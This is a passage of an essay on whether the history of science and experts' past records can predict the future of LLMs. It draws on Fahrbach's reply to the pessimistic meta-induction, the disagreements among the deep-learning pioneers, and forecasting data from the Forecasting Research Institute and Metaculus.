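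Fahrbach replies in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* that successful theories have been stable for most of the history of science, if that history is measured by research effort instead of years. The number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. He calculates that scientists have done at least 95% of all scientific work since 1915, and at least 80% since 1950. Scientists gave up every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, so those failures all come from the first 5% of the work.

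A supporter of LLMs could argue the same way. Most AI research probably dates from 2012 or later, and neural networks have led the field throughout that time. But Fahrbach's reply works less well for methods than for theories. More experiments give a false theory more chances to fail, whereas more work on LLMs mostly improves LLMs, and LeCun and Jones complain that too few people look for alternatives. Growing research effort might even displace LLMs sooner if some of it goes to rival methods.

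Displacing a method is also easier than refuting a theory. Support vector machines lost their dominance because something else worked better on the problems that mattered, not because anyone showed they were false. People still use them on small data sets.

Parts of a discarded theory often survive in its successor. Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although physicists later stopped believing in the ether that Fresnel had used to explain them. A successor to LLMs might likewise keep gradient descent, the transformer or a stage of text prediction, and both sides might then claim to have been right.

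Fahrbach also gives an example of a base rate that works. A review checked 49 highly cited clinical studies that had reported a treatment as effective. Later studies at least as large and well designed contradicted 16% of them and found weaker effects in another 16%. Anyone reading a new study of that kind has good reason to allow for about a one-in-three chance that it will fail in one of these two ways. The cases are similar, easy to count and numerous, and researchers chose them because they were highly cited, without knowing how they would turn out. The revival and its rival cases meet none of these conditions.

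Magnus and Callender think sweeping arguments from the history of science are a waste of time. Laudan's argument and its optimistic counterpart both require knowing roughly what share of current theories are true, and anyone who had independent grounds for knowing that would not need either argument. They recommend looking at the evidence for each theory separately. This is a little too harsh for AI, since researchers could in principle count dismissed methods and see how they fared, whereas nobody can do the same with true theories. But until somebody does, the reasons for and against a particular method matter more than the record of methods in general.

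### The winners of 2012 disagree

The people who were right about the revival now disagree about where AI is going, so trusting their judgment doesn't settle the debate. Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Sutskever and Ng all backed neural networks before most of the field did.

- **Hinton** thought by 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything, given a few more breakthroughs, and has since warned that it could threaten humanity's existence.
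- **LeCun** said again in Paris in September 2026 that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence.
- **Bengio** joined Hinton and Sutskever in May 2023 in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun and Ng publicly disagreed with such warnings.
- **Sutskever** believes that the age of scaling is over. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps 5 to 20 years away.
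- **Ng** wrote in his 2024 letter that he was more excited by new ideas than by further scaling.

The 2023 statement was about the dangers of AI, not the limits of LLMs, and someone can fear AI while expecting the dangerous kind to come from a different method. Bengio's signature is therefore weak evidence of whether he expects scaling to be enough. But the five clearly differ about how powerful AI may become and how soon.

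Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Ng and Sutskever were all right about neural networks, so that success is no reason to believe one of them over another when they disagree. Suppose that having been right about neural networks doubles the odds that a person's next claim about AI is true. If LeCun and Hinton make incompatible claims, the odds of both double, and whichever claim was more likely before is still more likely. The five also didn't reach their view of neural networks independently. Hinton taught Sutskever, and the Canadian programme brought Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Ng together, so the group's success is closer to one correct prediction than to five.

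Hinton's mistaken advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists is a harder test of how far a good record makes someone's predictions reliable, because it concerned image recognition, where his own method had succeeded. His mistake was partly to treat reading scans as a radiologist's whole job and partly to ignore how slowly hospitals change. He knew more than almost anyone about what a network could learn from pictures, but this gave him no special insight into the rest of a radiologist's work or the pace of change in hospitals.

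### Forecasts with dates

Recent forecasts with dates and numbers are better evidence than one historical case of whether experts are too cautious about AI. Forecasters recorded them before the outcome, so a researcher can count both the correct and the incorrect ones.

An unbiased expert, for whom the truth is as likely to be above the central estimate as below it, will still be too pessimistic half the time. A single case of pessimism, such as the dismissal of neural networks, is therefore almost no evidence of bias. If results exceed the expert's central estimate on nine or more questions out of ten, the expert was probably biased, since this would happen by luck only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but one new model can raise scores on many AI benchmarks at once, so ten benchmarks provide less evidence than ten independent questions.

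The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about AI from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This supports the view that experts are too cautious, and it is more relevant than the 1990s because it concerns current systems and experts. But it applies most directly to benchmarks. Experts could underestimate every test score and still be right that high scores will take a long time to change how hospitals or law firms work.

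Metaculus, a public forecasting website, provides evidence in the other direction. Its community's date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later between 2025 and 2026, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a conversation with human judges and an old video game, so the date could have moved later because nobody has put a single system through all of them. It could also have moved later because combining abilities in one system is harder than improving them separately.

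These two records are compatible because the experts forecast benchmark scores, while the Metaculus forecasters predicted when AI would have a set of abilities. Someone correcting for past errors should therefore raise expert estimates of next year's benchmark scores, but the same correction is not justified for predicted dates of general AI.
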